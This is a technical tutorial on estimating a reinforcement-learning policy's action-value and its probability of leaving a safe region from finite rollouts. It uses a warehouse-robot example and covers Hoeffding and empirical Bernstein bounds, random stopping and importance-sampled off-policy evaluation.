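# Estimating a policy's value from finite rollouts while bounding the probability of leaving a safe region

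## The two quantities to measure and why one does not replace the other

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Before anyone uses a policy, evaluators need to know how much reward it collects on average and how often it takes the agent somewhere unsafe. For most systems, they can't calculate either number from equations, so they run the policy many times, usually in a simulator, and estimate both from the runs.

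Measuring both quantities matters most for learned policies. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees that come with different ways of building a controller. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error without a model of how the system moves, it lists "none intrinsic", so any assurance about such a policy has to come from outside the training method.

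### A warehouse robot

A robot carries parcels through a warehouse. Its state consists of its position, speed and load, and the positions of the people and machines around it. Its actions are to drive, turn, stop, lift and put down. At every step it earns a reward between 0 and 1, higher when its deliveries go well. In state s, the robot is at the packing station with a parcel. The evaluators want to know what happens if it turns into the main aisle (action a) and then follows its policy π.

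A rollout is one run of the policy from s, with a as the first action, for H steps. The number H is the horizon. Wheels slip, people walk past, and the policy itself may choose at random, so two rollouts from the same start will differ. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of a rollout, its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1).

The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward received ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as an immediate one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A robot that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted return of 1/(1−γ) = 10. Every return therefore lies between 0 and 10, and the return range R is 10.

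The action-value q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) defines it with an infinite sum, whereas a rollout stops after H steps. The missing tail shrinks as H grows because γ^H shrinks.

The second quantity is the exit probability p, the probability that a rollout leaves the safe region, which is a set of states (here, the mapped aisles). A rollout exits if it reaches at least one state outside the region before the horizon, so a robot that enters an unmapped bay for one step counts the same as one that spends the afternoon there. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses the same convention. A longer horizon can raise p but not lower it, since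 it leaves more time to exit.

The exit probability is also an expectation. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) write it as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 if a rollout contains an exit and 0 if it does not, and they estimate it by the fraction of rollouts that contain an exit. One batch of rollouts therefore gives both estimates, since the policy's value is estimated by the average return.

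### Accuracy, exit probability and error probability

Three small numbers appear in every statement of this kind, and readers often take one for another.

| Number | Meaning | Origin | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ε | Largest error in the value estimate that the guarantee allows, in units of return | The evaluators choose it | 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Exit probability, p | True probability that a rollout leaves the region | It follows from the policy, the start, the region and the horizon | Unknown |
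| Error probability, δ | Probability, over the random rollouts, that the procedure yields a false guarantee | The evaluators choose it | 0.05 |

The confidence of a guarantee, 1−δ (here 95%), describes the evaluation procedure. If a thousand teams each repeated the whole evaluation with fresh rollouts, on average at most 50 of them would end up with a false guarantee. This does not mean that the robot stays in the aisles 95% of the time. A robot that leaves them in three runs out of ten could still have a valid guarantee, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 0.35.

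Papers add to the confusion by using the same symbol or term for different quantities. In Uesato, Kumar and colleagues' *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), ε is a threshold on the agent's failure rate, which is p here. "Failure probability" also has two meanings. Uesato and colleagues use it for the chance that the agent crashes or falls, while Weisz and colleagues use it for the chance that one of their value estimates is wrong. It helps to check which meaning a paper uses before copying a number from it.

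All the guarantees require independent rollouts, meaning that the outcomes of some give no information about the outcomes of the others. Evaluators achieve this by starting each run from the same state and action, with new random draws. A robot whose battery runs down from one run to the next breaks the condition, and so does a simulator that reuses its random seed. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) lists independence, with no memory or drift between rollouts, as one of its two key assumptions. The other, that the simulator matches reality exactly, is much harder to satisfy. The paper treats the simulator as a random number generator that produces one number per rollout. The steps within a rollout are not independent, since where the robot is now depends on where it was a moment ago, so a hundred rollouts of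 fifty steps count as a hundred observations, not five thousand.

The last tool is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, which matters here because the value estimate and the exit count come from the same rollouts, so an unlucky batch may spoil both. If the guarantee on value and the guarantee on exits are each false with probability at most 0.025, then both are true with probability at least 0.95. Weisz and colleagues do the same on a larger scale. Their planner may need many value estimates to all be successful, so they divide δ by the largest possible number of estimates and hold each one to that error probability.

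The union bound also shows how small risks add up along a rollout. Cohen and colleagues analyse a simple method that keeps, at each step, just enough states to hold 1−ρ of the probability. Each step leaves out at most ρ, but over H steps the escape probability can reach ρH. With ρ = 0.001 and fifty steps, that is 5%.

### Why the average return hides rare exits

Both averages are needed. Even if leaving the aisles lowers the robot's return, a good average return does not rule out a problem with exits.

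An estimate of expected return that is accurate to within 0.5 can fail to reveal exits from the safe region. Every return lies between 0 and 10, so an exit can change a rollout's return by at most 10. One exit in 1,000 rollouts therefore moves the average by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01, which is one-fiftieth of the accuracy target. In general, exits with probability p can shift the expected return by at most pR, where R = 10 is the maximum return, so a shift of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.05. Even if one run in twenty left the aisles and lost its entire return, the expected return would change by no more than the error that the evaluators agreed to tolerate.

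Discounting makes the average even less sensitive to exits. A robot that leaves the aisles at step 20 has already collected its early rewards, and the rewards from that step on add at most 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.2 to its return. One such exit in 1,000 rollouts therefore changes the average by at most about 0.001. Exits can even raise the average, because a robot that cuts through an unmapped bay may well deliver its parcel sooner.

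Penalizing exits in the reward, even heavily, does not replace measuring their probability separately. Suppose each exit subtracts 10,000 from the return. With p = 0.001, the expected return falls by about 10, the full width of the original scale. But evaluators observe only an average over a finite number of rollouts, and the penalty enters that average only if an exit occurs among them. In 500 rollouts, there is a chance of about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that no exit occurs and the average includes no penalty. The penalty also widens the range of returns about a thousandfold, which increases the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy.

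Uesato and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so a car that causes accidents more often than once in 100 million miles is worse than no car. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car's accident rate is lower than that.

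Their experiments show that this problem occurs in trained agents. One task was to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, with any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. After 300,000 training episodes, the agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would see no falls about 91% of the time. The experiment dates from 2018 and concerns one simulated body, but the 91% follows from the failure rate alone and would be the same for any system with the same failure rate.

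Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three language models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers they varied systematically. On one problem template, two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy had estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, a factor of 2.4. On a test of a thousand questions, each model would most likely make at most one mistake, so their scores would look the same. With enough questions, average accuracy would show the difference, because accuracy is one minus the failure rate. But a discounted return combines exits from the safe region with everything else that affects the reward, and more rollouts will not separate the effect of exits from the rest.

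So one has to count exits directly, but observing zero exits does not mean their probability is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites a 2,800-rollout evaluation of a language model in which one kind of misbehaviour never occurred, and argues that such results leave open how rare the failures are. The exact rate does remain unknown, but if the rollouts are independent, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on it.

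Exit probability cannot replace value either. A robot that never moves from the packing station has an exit probability of zero but makes no deliveries.

### What "safe region" means

Researchers use "safe region" and similar terms for three different things. Exits are counted the same way in each case, since counting only requires checking whether each state the rollout visits is inside the region. But how much a low count matters depends heavily on which meaning is intended.

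In robotics, the region is a set of hazard-free states. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, start from the admissible states, in which the robot respects its joint limits and touches no obstacle. Admissibility is not enough, because a warehouse robot at full speed one metre from a rack has hit nothing yet but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore look for a control-invariant set, meaning a set A such that, for every state x in A, some permitted action u leads to a next state f(x,u) that is also in A. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes the same idea in terms of failure states, which often include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy with a fixed rule can stay safe forever with probability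 1 if it starts outside the largest control-invariant safe set.

The definition requires only that a suitable action exists, not that the policy under test takes it, so a robot that starts inside a control-invariant set can still have a high exit probability. Lunardi and colleagues point out that exact control-invariant sets generally cannot be obtained for nonlinear systems, and that an approximate set loses the guarantee. They also propose broader sets that the robot may leave for a few steps as long as it can return. Their safety argument covers such an excursion, but it still counts as an exit.

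In planning theory, the region is defined by how well the planner can estimate the values of its states, not by hazard. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, estimate action-values by rollouts in a simulator and keep a "core set" of state-action pairs from which they can extrapolate to similar pairs. When a rollout meets a pair too unlike the core set, their algorithm adds the pair and restarts. Weisz and colleagues turn this into a subroutine called MEASURE, which runs H-step rollouts from a given state and action. It returns the average return if every rollout stayed in the region, and otherwise the first state outside it. The average carries a guarantee for every policy that agrees with π inside the region, whatever that policy does elsewhere. An exit here means that the value depends on behaviour about which the planner has too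 little information.

Finally, Cohen and colleagues define the region as a set of states that holds most of the policy's trajectories. They call a set ρ-safe if a random trajectory escapes it with probability at most ρ. They look for a small ρ-safe set, because the set of all states has escape probability 0 but is useless. Keeping only the most visited states does not work either. In their example, a "lite" edition of an office program that kept only the most popular 90% of states might lack the option to save. Such a region is specific to one policy, and a different policy in the same warehouse may have a completely different one.

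Suppose the evaluators establish p ≤ 0.01 for the warehouse robot. If the region is free of hazards, at most one run in a hundred meets a hazard before the horizon. If the region holds the states with well-estimated values, at most one run in a hundred depends on poorly known behaviour. If it holds most of the robot's usual routes, the bound limits how often the robot does something unusual, but the usual routes may still be dangerous. For example, the robot's behaviour in the mapped aisles is well known, but a person could still be standing in one of them.

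### The order of work

1. Fix the region, the horizon H and the targets before any run. For the warehouse these are the mapped aisles, a horizon long enough to make the missing tail of the return small, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Evaluators who redraw the region after they have seen where the robot went can make any number of exits disappear.
2. Run n independent rollouts from s with first action a. For each one, record the return and whether it contained an exit.
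3. Compute two bounds, each with its share of δ: one on the distance between the average return and the action-value, one on the exit probability. Vincent and colleagues obtain bounds on expected cost and on failure probability in this way, from simulated rollouts and without assumptions about the shape of the distribution.
4. Combine the two with the union bound into a single statement that holds with probability at least 1−δ.

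## Estimating an action-value by averaging rollouts

To estimate the action-value q^π(s,a), the evaluators run a simple loop:

1. Reset the simulator to state s.
2. Take action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and record the reward r₀.
3. Let the policy choose every later action until the rollout has produced H rewards.
4. Multiply each reward r_t by γ^t and add up the results to get the return G.
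5. Repeat this n times with fresh random draws, and average the n returns.

If five rollouts return 6.1, 7.4, 5.8, 6.9 and 6.3, the estimate is their average, 6.5. A real evaluation needs far more rollouts, and the number depends on ε, δ and the range of returns.

Step 2 matters because a policy may never choose the action *a* on its own. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, explains that a deterministic policy produces returns for only one action in each state, so the estimates for the other actions never improve. Forcing the first action solves this problem for the state-action pair being evaluated.

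The average includes every rollout, even those that left the safe region. Without them, it would estimate the expected return given that the robot stays inside, instead of the action-value.

### Why the average is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its expectation equals the quantity it estimates. Let q_H(s,a) be the expected sum of the first H discounted rewards. Each rollout is a random draw from the process that defines q_H, so each return has expectation q_H, and

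E[(G₁ + … + G_n)/n] = (1/n) × n × q_H = q_H.

This holds even if the rollouts depend on one another, but independence affects the size of the error. If each return has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent returns has standard deviation σ/√n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rollouts.

That formula does not include the number of states. In the textbook's blackjack example, which has 200 states, the program plays whole games and averages the returns that follow each state. The estimates are rougher for hands with a usable ace (one that can count as 11 without going over 21) because those hands are less common. Someone interested in a single hand can start every game from it and ignore the others. The warehouse evaluators do the same with the packing station, so the number of other positions the robot could occupy does not matter.

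Researchers have often picked n by intuition. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (Sajed, Chung and White, 2018) lists the choices in earlier experiments, which range from 10 rollouts per state on a physical system to 5,000 on benchmark problems, and notes that none came with a guarantee on the error. The paper also separates the sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of rollouts, from the error caused by cutting each rollout off at a finite length. Adding rollouts reduces only the sampling error.

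### What the simulator must allow

The loop needs a simulator that can return to s any number of times. Yin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access that allow this. With random access, the user can set the simulator to any state. This is hard to support because a state is a long list of positions, orientations and velocities, and most combinations of plausible-looking numbers are physically impossible, with objects overlapping. With local access, the user can return only to states the simulator has already visited. Local access is enough here, and any simulator that can save and restore its internal state offers it. The evaluators drive the simulated robot to the packing station once, save that state and restore it before every rollout.

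The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the speed of a forklift around the corner, and not just what the robot's sensors detect. But it should not fix the random draws. Some simulators also save the state of their random number generator, so each restored run replays the same slips and the same pedestrians. The average of a thousand such rollouts is still unbiased if the original seed was random, but it is no more accurate than a single return. Setting a new seed after each restore solves the problem, and it is easy to check that two rollouts from s differ.

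### Where to cut a rollout off

A rollout of H steps leaves out the rewards from step H on. Each of them is at most 1, so the missing part is at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H/(1−γ).

Suppose the evaluators allow a cut-off error of up to a quarter of their 0.5 accuracy target, or 0.125, and leave the rest for sampling error. They need 0.9^H × 10 ≤ 0.125, which gives H ≥ ln(80)/(−ln 0.9) ≈ 41.6. They therefore need 42 steps, which keep the cut-off error to at most 0.120.

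A simpler formula avoids the logarithm of γ:

H = ln(4/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.5 it gives 43.8, which rounds up to 44 steps. It never gives too few steps, because −ln γ is always larger than 1−γ. Either choice is fine for the warehouse, as long as the evaluators choose before the runs and use the same H when they count exits.

The required rollout length grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, but it is very sensitive to the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the same allowed error of 0.125, a rollout needs 666 steps. Yin and colleagues' algorithm counts length differently. Its rollout of length n contains n+1 rewards, so the cut-off error is γ^(n+1)/(1−γ).

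Since rewards are never negative here, the cut-off can only make the estimate too low:

q_H ≤ q^π ≤ q_H + γ^H/(1−γ).

Adding half of the largest possible tail to the average would therefore halve the worst-case error, and 36 steps would then be enough to keep that error within 0.125. Few evaluators do this, because simulating six more steps usually takes little computation.

### Stopping at a random time

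A fixed cut-off leaves an error that no number of rollouts removes. Evaluators can get rid of it by stopping each rollout at random.

After each reward, the rollout stops with probability 1−γ, which is 0.1 for the warehouse. The estimate is the undiscounted sum of the rewards up to that point. The reward at step t enters the sum only if the rollout is still running, which has probability γ^t, so in expectation this has the same effect as multiplying the reward by γ^t. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) proves that this estimate is unbiased for the full, infinite-horizon action-value, and *Parameter Critic* (2020) cites a proof that its variance is finite. But the Hoeffding bound does not apply, because it requires a finite range and the sum has no upper limit when a rollout can run for any number of steps.

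The evaluators can restore the range of 0 to 10 by keeping only the reward at the random stopping time and multiplying it by 1/(1−γ). The rollout stops at step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, so the factor 1−γ cancels and the expectation is again the action-value. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) gives a closely related identity, in which the action-value is the first reward plus γ/(1−γ) times the expected reward at a random later step.

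In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) split the discounting between random stopping and reward weighting. Their rollout stops with probability 1−√γ at each step, and they multiply the reward at step t by γ^(t/2). The chance of reaching step t is also γ^(t/2), so the reward's expected weight is γ^t, as required. The sum can't exceed 1/(1−√γ), about 19.5 for the warehouse.

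All of these add noise. If we fix one infinite run of the robot and average over the stopping time, we get the ordinary discounted return, so the random stop can only increase the variance. *Simulating Discounted Costs* (Fox and Glynn, 1989) shows this for the sum up to a random stop.

To see how much noise they add, suppose each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the other steps, so that the true value is 5.

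| Estimate from one rollout | Largest possible result | Average number of steps | Standard deviation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, cut off at 42 steps | 9.9 | 42 | 1.15 | 0.06 too low |
| Plain sum up to a random stop | No limit | 10 | 5.00 | None |
| Last reward times 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.00 | None |
| Sum with split discounting | 19.5 | 19.5 | 3.03 | None |

To bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.1, the fixed cut-off needs 132 rollouts, or about 5,500 simulated steps. The plain sum and the last reward each need 2,500 rollouts, or about 25,000 steps, and split discounting needs about 18,000 steps. The comparison depends on the rewards. If every step gave a reward of exactly 1, the last reward times 10 would equal 10 every time, while the plain sum would vary widely.

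In theory, the random stop is more accurate than a fixed cut-off once the computing budget t is large enough. Fox and Glynn show that the error of the random-stop average falls like 1/√t, the usual rate. With a fixed cut-off, the evaluators have to keep lengthening the rollouts as the budget grows, and even at the best lengths the error falls only like √(log t / t). But Fox and Glynn add that the fixed cut-off may still be more accurate when the budget is modest and the discounting is heavy. The warehouse is such a case. In the coin-flip example, the evaluators could extend their rollouts to 190 steps before the fixed cut-off took as much computation as the random stop for the same precision, and by then its bias would be about 0.00000001. In *Optimal unbiased estimation for expected cumulative discounted cost*, Cui, Fu and colleagues derive the best distribution for the stopping time and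 work out when the best random stop beats a fixed cut-off.

Fixed-length rollouts are also better for counting exits. The exit probability p is defined over H steps, and a rollout that stops early may miss an exit. With a stopping probability of 0.1 per step, only about 4% of rollouts are still running at step 30, so a robot that tends to leave the aisles around then would look almost perfectly safe. Evaluators who want to estimate both the action-value and p from one batch should run every rollout for H steps.

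### Using rollouts of another policy

Sometimes the evaluators can't run π. The warehouse may have no good simulator, only logs of the real robot under its old policy β, and the manager may not want to try a new policy around people. Estimating the value of one policy from runs of another is called off-policy evaluation.

The standard tool is importance sampling. For each logged rollout that began with action a in state s, the evaluators compute a weight, the product of the ratios of action probabilities after the first action:

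w = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_(H−1)|s_(H−1))/β(a_(H−1)|s_(H−1))].

They then average wG instead of G. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to have produced a rollout's actions, that rollout counts double.

Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain why this average is unbiased and check the proof in the theorem prover HOL4. The expectation of G under π is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times return. Multiplying and dividing each term by the rollout's probability under β turns this into an expectation under β, with each return weighted by the ratio of the rollout's probability under π to its probability under β. Each rollout probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so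 they cancel in the ratio. The evaluators therefore need to know only how likely each policy was to choose each action, not how wheels slip or where people walk.

The proof requires that every rollout possible under π also be possible under β. If the old policy always turned left, its rollouts provide no information about turning right. Yeager and colleagues illustrate this with insulin dosing, where the logs are useful only if the old policy varied the dose at random. They suggest capping the random variation so that no patient gets a dangerous dose.

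The same argument applies to any quantity evaluators can compute from a logged rollout, including the indicator of whether it left the safe region. Evaluators can also choose β to make exits common, which helps when they are very rare under π.

### How the weights grow

The weight w is a product of H−1 factors, so it can be large even when each factor is close to 1. Suppose the old robot chooses between two routes with equal probability at each step, and the new one prefers one of them with probability 0.6. No single ratio exceeds 1.2, but a 42-step rollout has 41 free choices, so the largest weight is 1.2⁴¹ ≈ 1,764, and a weighted return can reach about 17,400 instead of 10. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a guarantee for importance sampling needs a bound on this product as well as on the return, and the number of rollouts in a Hoeffding guarantee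 grows with the square of the range of the weighted return.

The effect is worse when the policies differ more. If the new robot always takes the preferred route, a logged rollout gets a nonzero weight only if the old robot took that route 41 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 2.2 trillion. With a million logged rollouts, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, whatever the new policy's true value. The estimate is still unbiased because, in the rare cases where it isn't zero, it is enormous.

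An action at step 30 cannot affect a reward at step 10, so the reward at step t needs to be weighted only by the ratios up to step t. This per-decision weighting reduces the largest possible result in the 0.6 example from about 17,400 to about 304. That maximum still grows exponentially with H, because 1.2 × 0.9 is greater than 1.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), addresses high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which uses old logs to compute a lower bound that the new policy's value exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. He starts from the observation that importance-weighted returns have a long upper tail. When he weighted 500,000 rollouts in a small grid world, more than 70% of the results fell into the first bar of the histogram, with a thin tail extending far to the right.

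For a lower bound, one can cut off that tail by replacing each weighted return Z with min(Z, c). If returns are nonnegative, this cannot raise the expectation, so any valid lower bound on the mean of the clipped values is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The clipped values lie between 0 and c, so the bound no longer depends on the largest possible weighted return. Thomas derived a new inequality that exploits this clipping. Choosing c involves a compromise, because a smaller c reduces noise but discards more of the policy's true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that c must be fixed independently of the rollouts used to compute the bound. In practice, evaluators can set aside part of the logs to choose it. The survey adds that if rewards can be negative, evaluators need a known lower limit on the return so they can first shift the returns to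 be nonnegative.

Thomas tested the method on a digital marketing problem, in which a policy's value is the rate at which users click. From 100,000 logged trajectories, he obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate. This was higher than the old policy's observed rate of 0.00432, so the evidence favoured switching. The new policy's true rate was about 0.00496, an improvement of about 15%, although the lower bound supported an improvement of only about 3%.

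The bounds are cautious because their guarantee is exact. Thomas also compared methods on samples from a skewed distribution, allowing each a 5% error rate. The exact inequalities produced no false bounds in a million trials. A bootstrap method, which resamples the data to estimate its variability, gave tighter bounds but was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time.

### What has improved since

Much of the later work gives up exactness to use less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) observes that the 2015 bounds can require too much data to be practical, especially in robotics, and uses approximate bootstrap intervals instead. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extend the doubly robust estimator, which predicts the value with a learned model and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. In their experiments,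 their version's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods.

The economics survey also covers a result by Kallus and Uehara (2022) that bears on the growth of the weights. If an estimator uses the structure of a Markov decision process, the best achievable variance grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. This helps with long rollouts, but the result holds in the limit of large samples and requires good estimates of several auxiliary quantities, so it does not give evaluators a valid bound from, say, 500 logged rollouts.

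Other research changes the clipping itself. The survey describes work from 2024 that smooths the weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off at c, with bounds that remain valid when the same data are used to choose among policies. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes two new rules for where to truncate. It tested them on letter recognition, where a policy picks one of 26 letters and the data come from a policy that sometimes picks at random. Both rules gave more accurate estimates than ordinary importance sampling. However, each letter was a separate decision, so the test did not involve a product of 41 ratios.

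*PERRY* (2025) incorporates auxiliary data into the confidence intervals. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) examines the puzzling finding that importance weights can work better with probabilities estimated from the logs than with the old policy's true probabilities. The simple proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply to estimated probabilities because it relies on the true ones.

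The warehouse logs are most useful if the new policy differs from the old one in only a few decisions per rollout. If it differs at most steps and a trustworthy simulator exists, running the new policy there is far more efficient than reweighting the old one's logs. Reweighting also weakens any conclusion about exits, because the new policy's exit probability can be as large as the old one's multiplied by the largest weight. If that weight is 1,764, a proven limit of 0.001 for the old policy becomes a limit of 1.764 for the new one, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1.

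## Turning a number of rollouts into an error guarantee

The average of n returns is correct in expectation, but the evaluators get only one batch of rollouts, and the average of that batch may be far from the true value. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how often this happens. If n independent returns all lie in an interval of length R, then

P(|average − q_H| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/R²).

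Here q_H is the expected return of an H-step rollout, so the inequality covers only the sampling error, to which the cut-off error must be added. The only fact about the returns that the evaluators need is their range, which is 10 for the warehouse. The inequality also applies to exit counts, although sharper bounds exist for those.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof takes six short steps.

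1. **Exponentiate.** Let S be the sum of the n deviations G_i − q_H. The average is too high by at least ε exactly when S ≥ nε. For any λ > 0, that is the same event as e^(λS) ≥ e^(λnε).
2. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A nonnegative quantity Y can't often be much larger than its expectation: P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c. The probability in step 1 is therefore at most e^(−λnε) E[e^(λS)].
3. **Split the expectation.** e^(λS) is a product of n factors, one per rollout. Because the rollouts are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations.
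4. **Bound each factor.** Hoeffding's lemma limits the expectation of each factor to e^(λ²R²/8).
5. **Choose λ.** The bound is now exp(−λnε + nλ²R²/8), and it holds for every positive λ. It is smallest at λ = 4ε/R², where it equals exp(−2nε²/R²).
6. **Repeat for averages that are too low.** The same argument gives the same bound, and the union bound adds the two, hence the factor 2.

The guarantee rests mainly on the lemma in step 4, which follows from a bound on variance. A return confined to an interval of length R has variance at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the rollouts return the smallest possible value and half the largest. As a function of λ, the logarithm of the factor's expectation has value zero and slope zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of the return under a reweighted distribution. The reweighted return still lies in the same interval, so the second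 derivative is at most R²/4 and the logarithm is at most λ²R²/8.

Independence matters only in step 3 and the range only in step 4, but an error in either invalidates the result. The range is easy to get wrong. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) correct an earlier safety proof that bounded expected returns where it needed to bound individual returns, which can be much larger. They also know of no way to apply the inequality to action-values computed from a learned model, so they use averages of independent returns instead.

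### How many rollouts the evaluators need

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives three versions of the same formula:

- rollouts needed: n = R² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)
- error guaranteed: ε = R √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))
- error probability: δ = 2 exp(−2nε²/R²)

The warehouse evaluators reserve half of their error probability of 0.05 for the exit bound, which leaves δ = 0.025 for the value estimate. If they limit the sampling error to 0.125, a quarter of the accuracy target, as they did for the cut-off error, they need 100 × ln(80)/(2 × 0.125²) rollouts, or 14,023 when rounded up.

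That is stricter than the target requires, because the two errors then add up to at most 0.25, half of the permitted 0.5. With 42-step rollouts, the cut-off error is at most 0.120, so the sampling error can be as large as 0.38, and 1,518 rollouts are enough. Lengthening the rollouts to 51 steps brings the cut-off error below 0.05, which leaves 0.45 for sampling and reduces the number of rollouts to 1,082. The total number of simulated steps also falls, from about 64,000 to about 55,000.

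If the budget is fixed, the other two versions are more useful. With 100 rollouts, the guaranteed error is 1.48, nearly three times the target. With 500 rollouts, the inequality guarantees only that the probability of an error of 0.45 or more is at most 0.26.

| Sampling error ε | Error probability δ | Discount factor γ | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 1,082 |
| 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 4,328 |
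| 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 14,023 |
| 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.9 | 1,651 |
| 0.45 | 0.000025 | 0.9 | 2,788 |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.99 | 108,199 |

Halving ε quadruples n, because n is inversely proportional to ε². Reducing δ requires far fewer extra rollouts. Dividing δ by ten adds 569 rollouts, whatever its starting value, so a guarantee a thousand times less likely to be false takes only 2.6 times as many rollouts. This makes it practical to evaluate many state-action pairs at once. For a thousand pairs, the union bound requires each estimate to have an error probability of 0.000025, which raises the number of rollouts per pair from 1,082 to 2,788.

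The discount factor has the largest effect. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the return range from 10 to 100 and multiplies n by 100. Each rollout must also run for 757 steps instead of 51 to keep the cut-off error below 0.05. The evaluation then takes about 82 million simulated steps, roughly 1,500 times as many as before. But an error of 0.45 is a far stricter requirement when returns range from 0 to 100 than when they range from 0 to 10. If an error of 4.5 is acceptable on the larger range, the evaluation still needs only 1,082 rollouts.

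### When a lower bound is enough

Often the evaluators only need to know that the policy's value is not too low. They can then skip step 6 of the proof, and ln(2/δ) becomes ln(1/δ). For the same ε and δ, they need 911 rollouts instead of 1,082.

A lower bound also needs no allowance for the cut-off when rewards are never negative, because then q_H ≤ q^π and any lower bound on q_H is also a lower bound on q^π. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for infinite-horizon tasks. If rewards can be negative but have a known minimum, the paper subtracts the largest loss that could follow the cut-off.

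Their paper uses lower bounds from rollouts to guarantee performance on tasks where the policy has never been run. They sample tasks at random, compute a lower bound for each from its own rollouts, and combine these bounds into a guarantee for the next task drawn from the same source. In one example, an agent has to cross a short grid without slipping, and each task has its own slip probability. With 250 tasks and 1,000 rollouts per task, the performance guaranteed at 99% confidence was close to the true performance.

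### Using the observed spread of the returns

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst case, in which every return is either 0 or 10 and the standard deviation is 5. Real returns usually vary much less. In the coin-flip example of the previous section, the standard deviation was 1.15.

If the evaluators knew the true standard deviation σ, they could use Bennett's inequality. For large n, its error bound is about 2σ/R times Hoeffding's, so σ = 1 would make the bound one-fifth as large. But they don't know σ, and substituting the sample standard deviation would void the guarantee, because a batch of rollouts that happens to vary too little would produce a bound that is too small.

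Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solve this with a bound that uses only observed quantities. If s is the sample standard deviation of the returns, then with probability at least 1−δ the average is within

s √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) + 7R ln(4/δ)/(3(n−1))

of q_H. Their theorem is one-sided and contains ln(2/δ). Covering both directions turns this into ln(4/δ).

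The proof first shows that the true standard deviation σ is unlikely to exceed s by more than R √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n−1)). It then puts this upper limit into Bennett's inequality and combines the two statements with a union bound. The factor 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about σ. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes a small improvement by Gao and Zhou, who replace n−1 with n when there are at least five observations.

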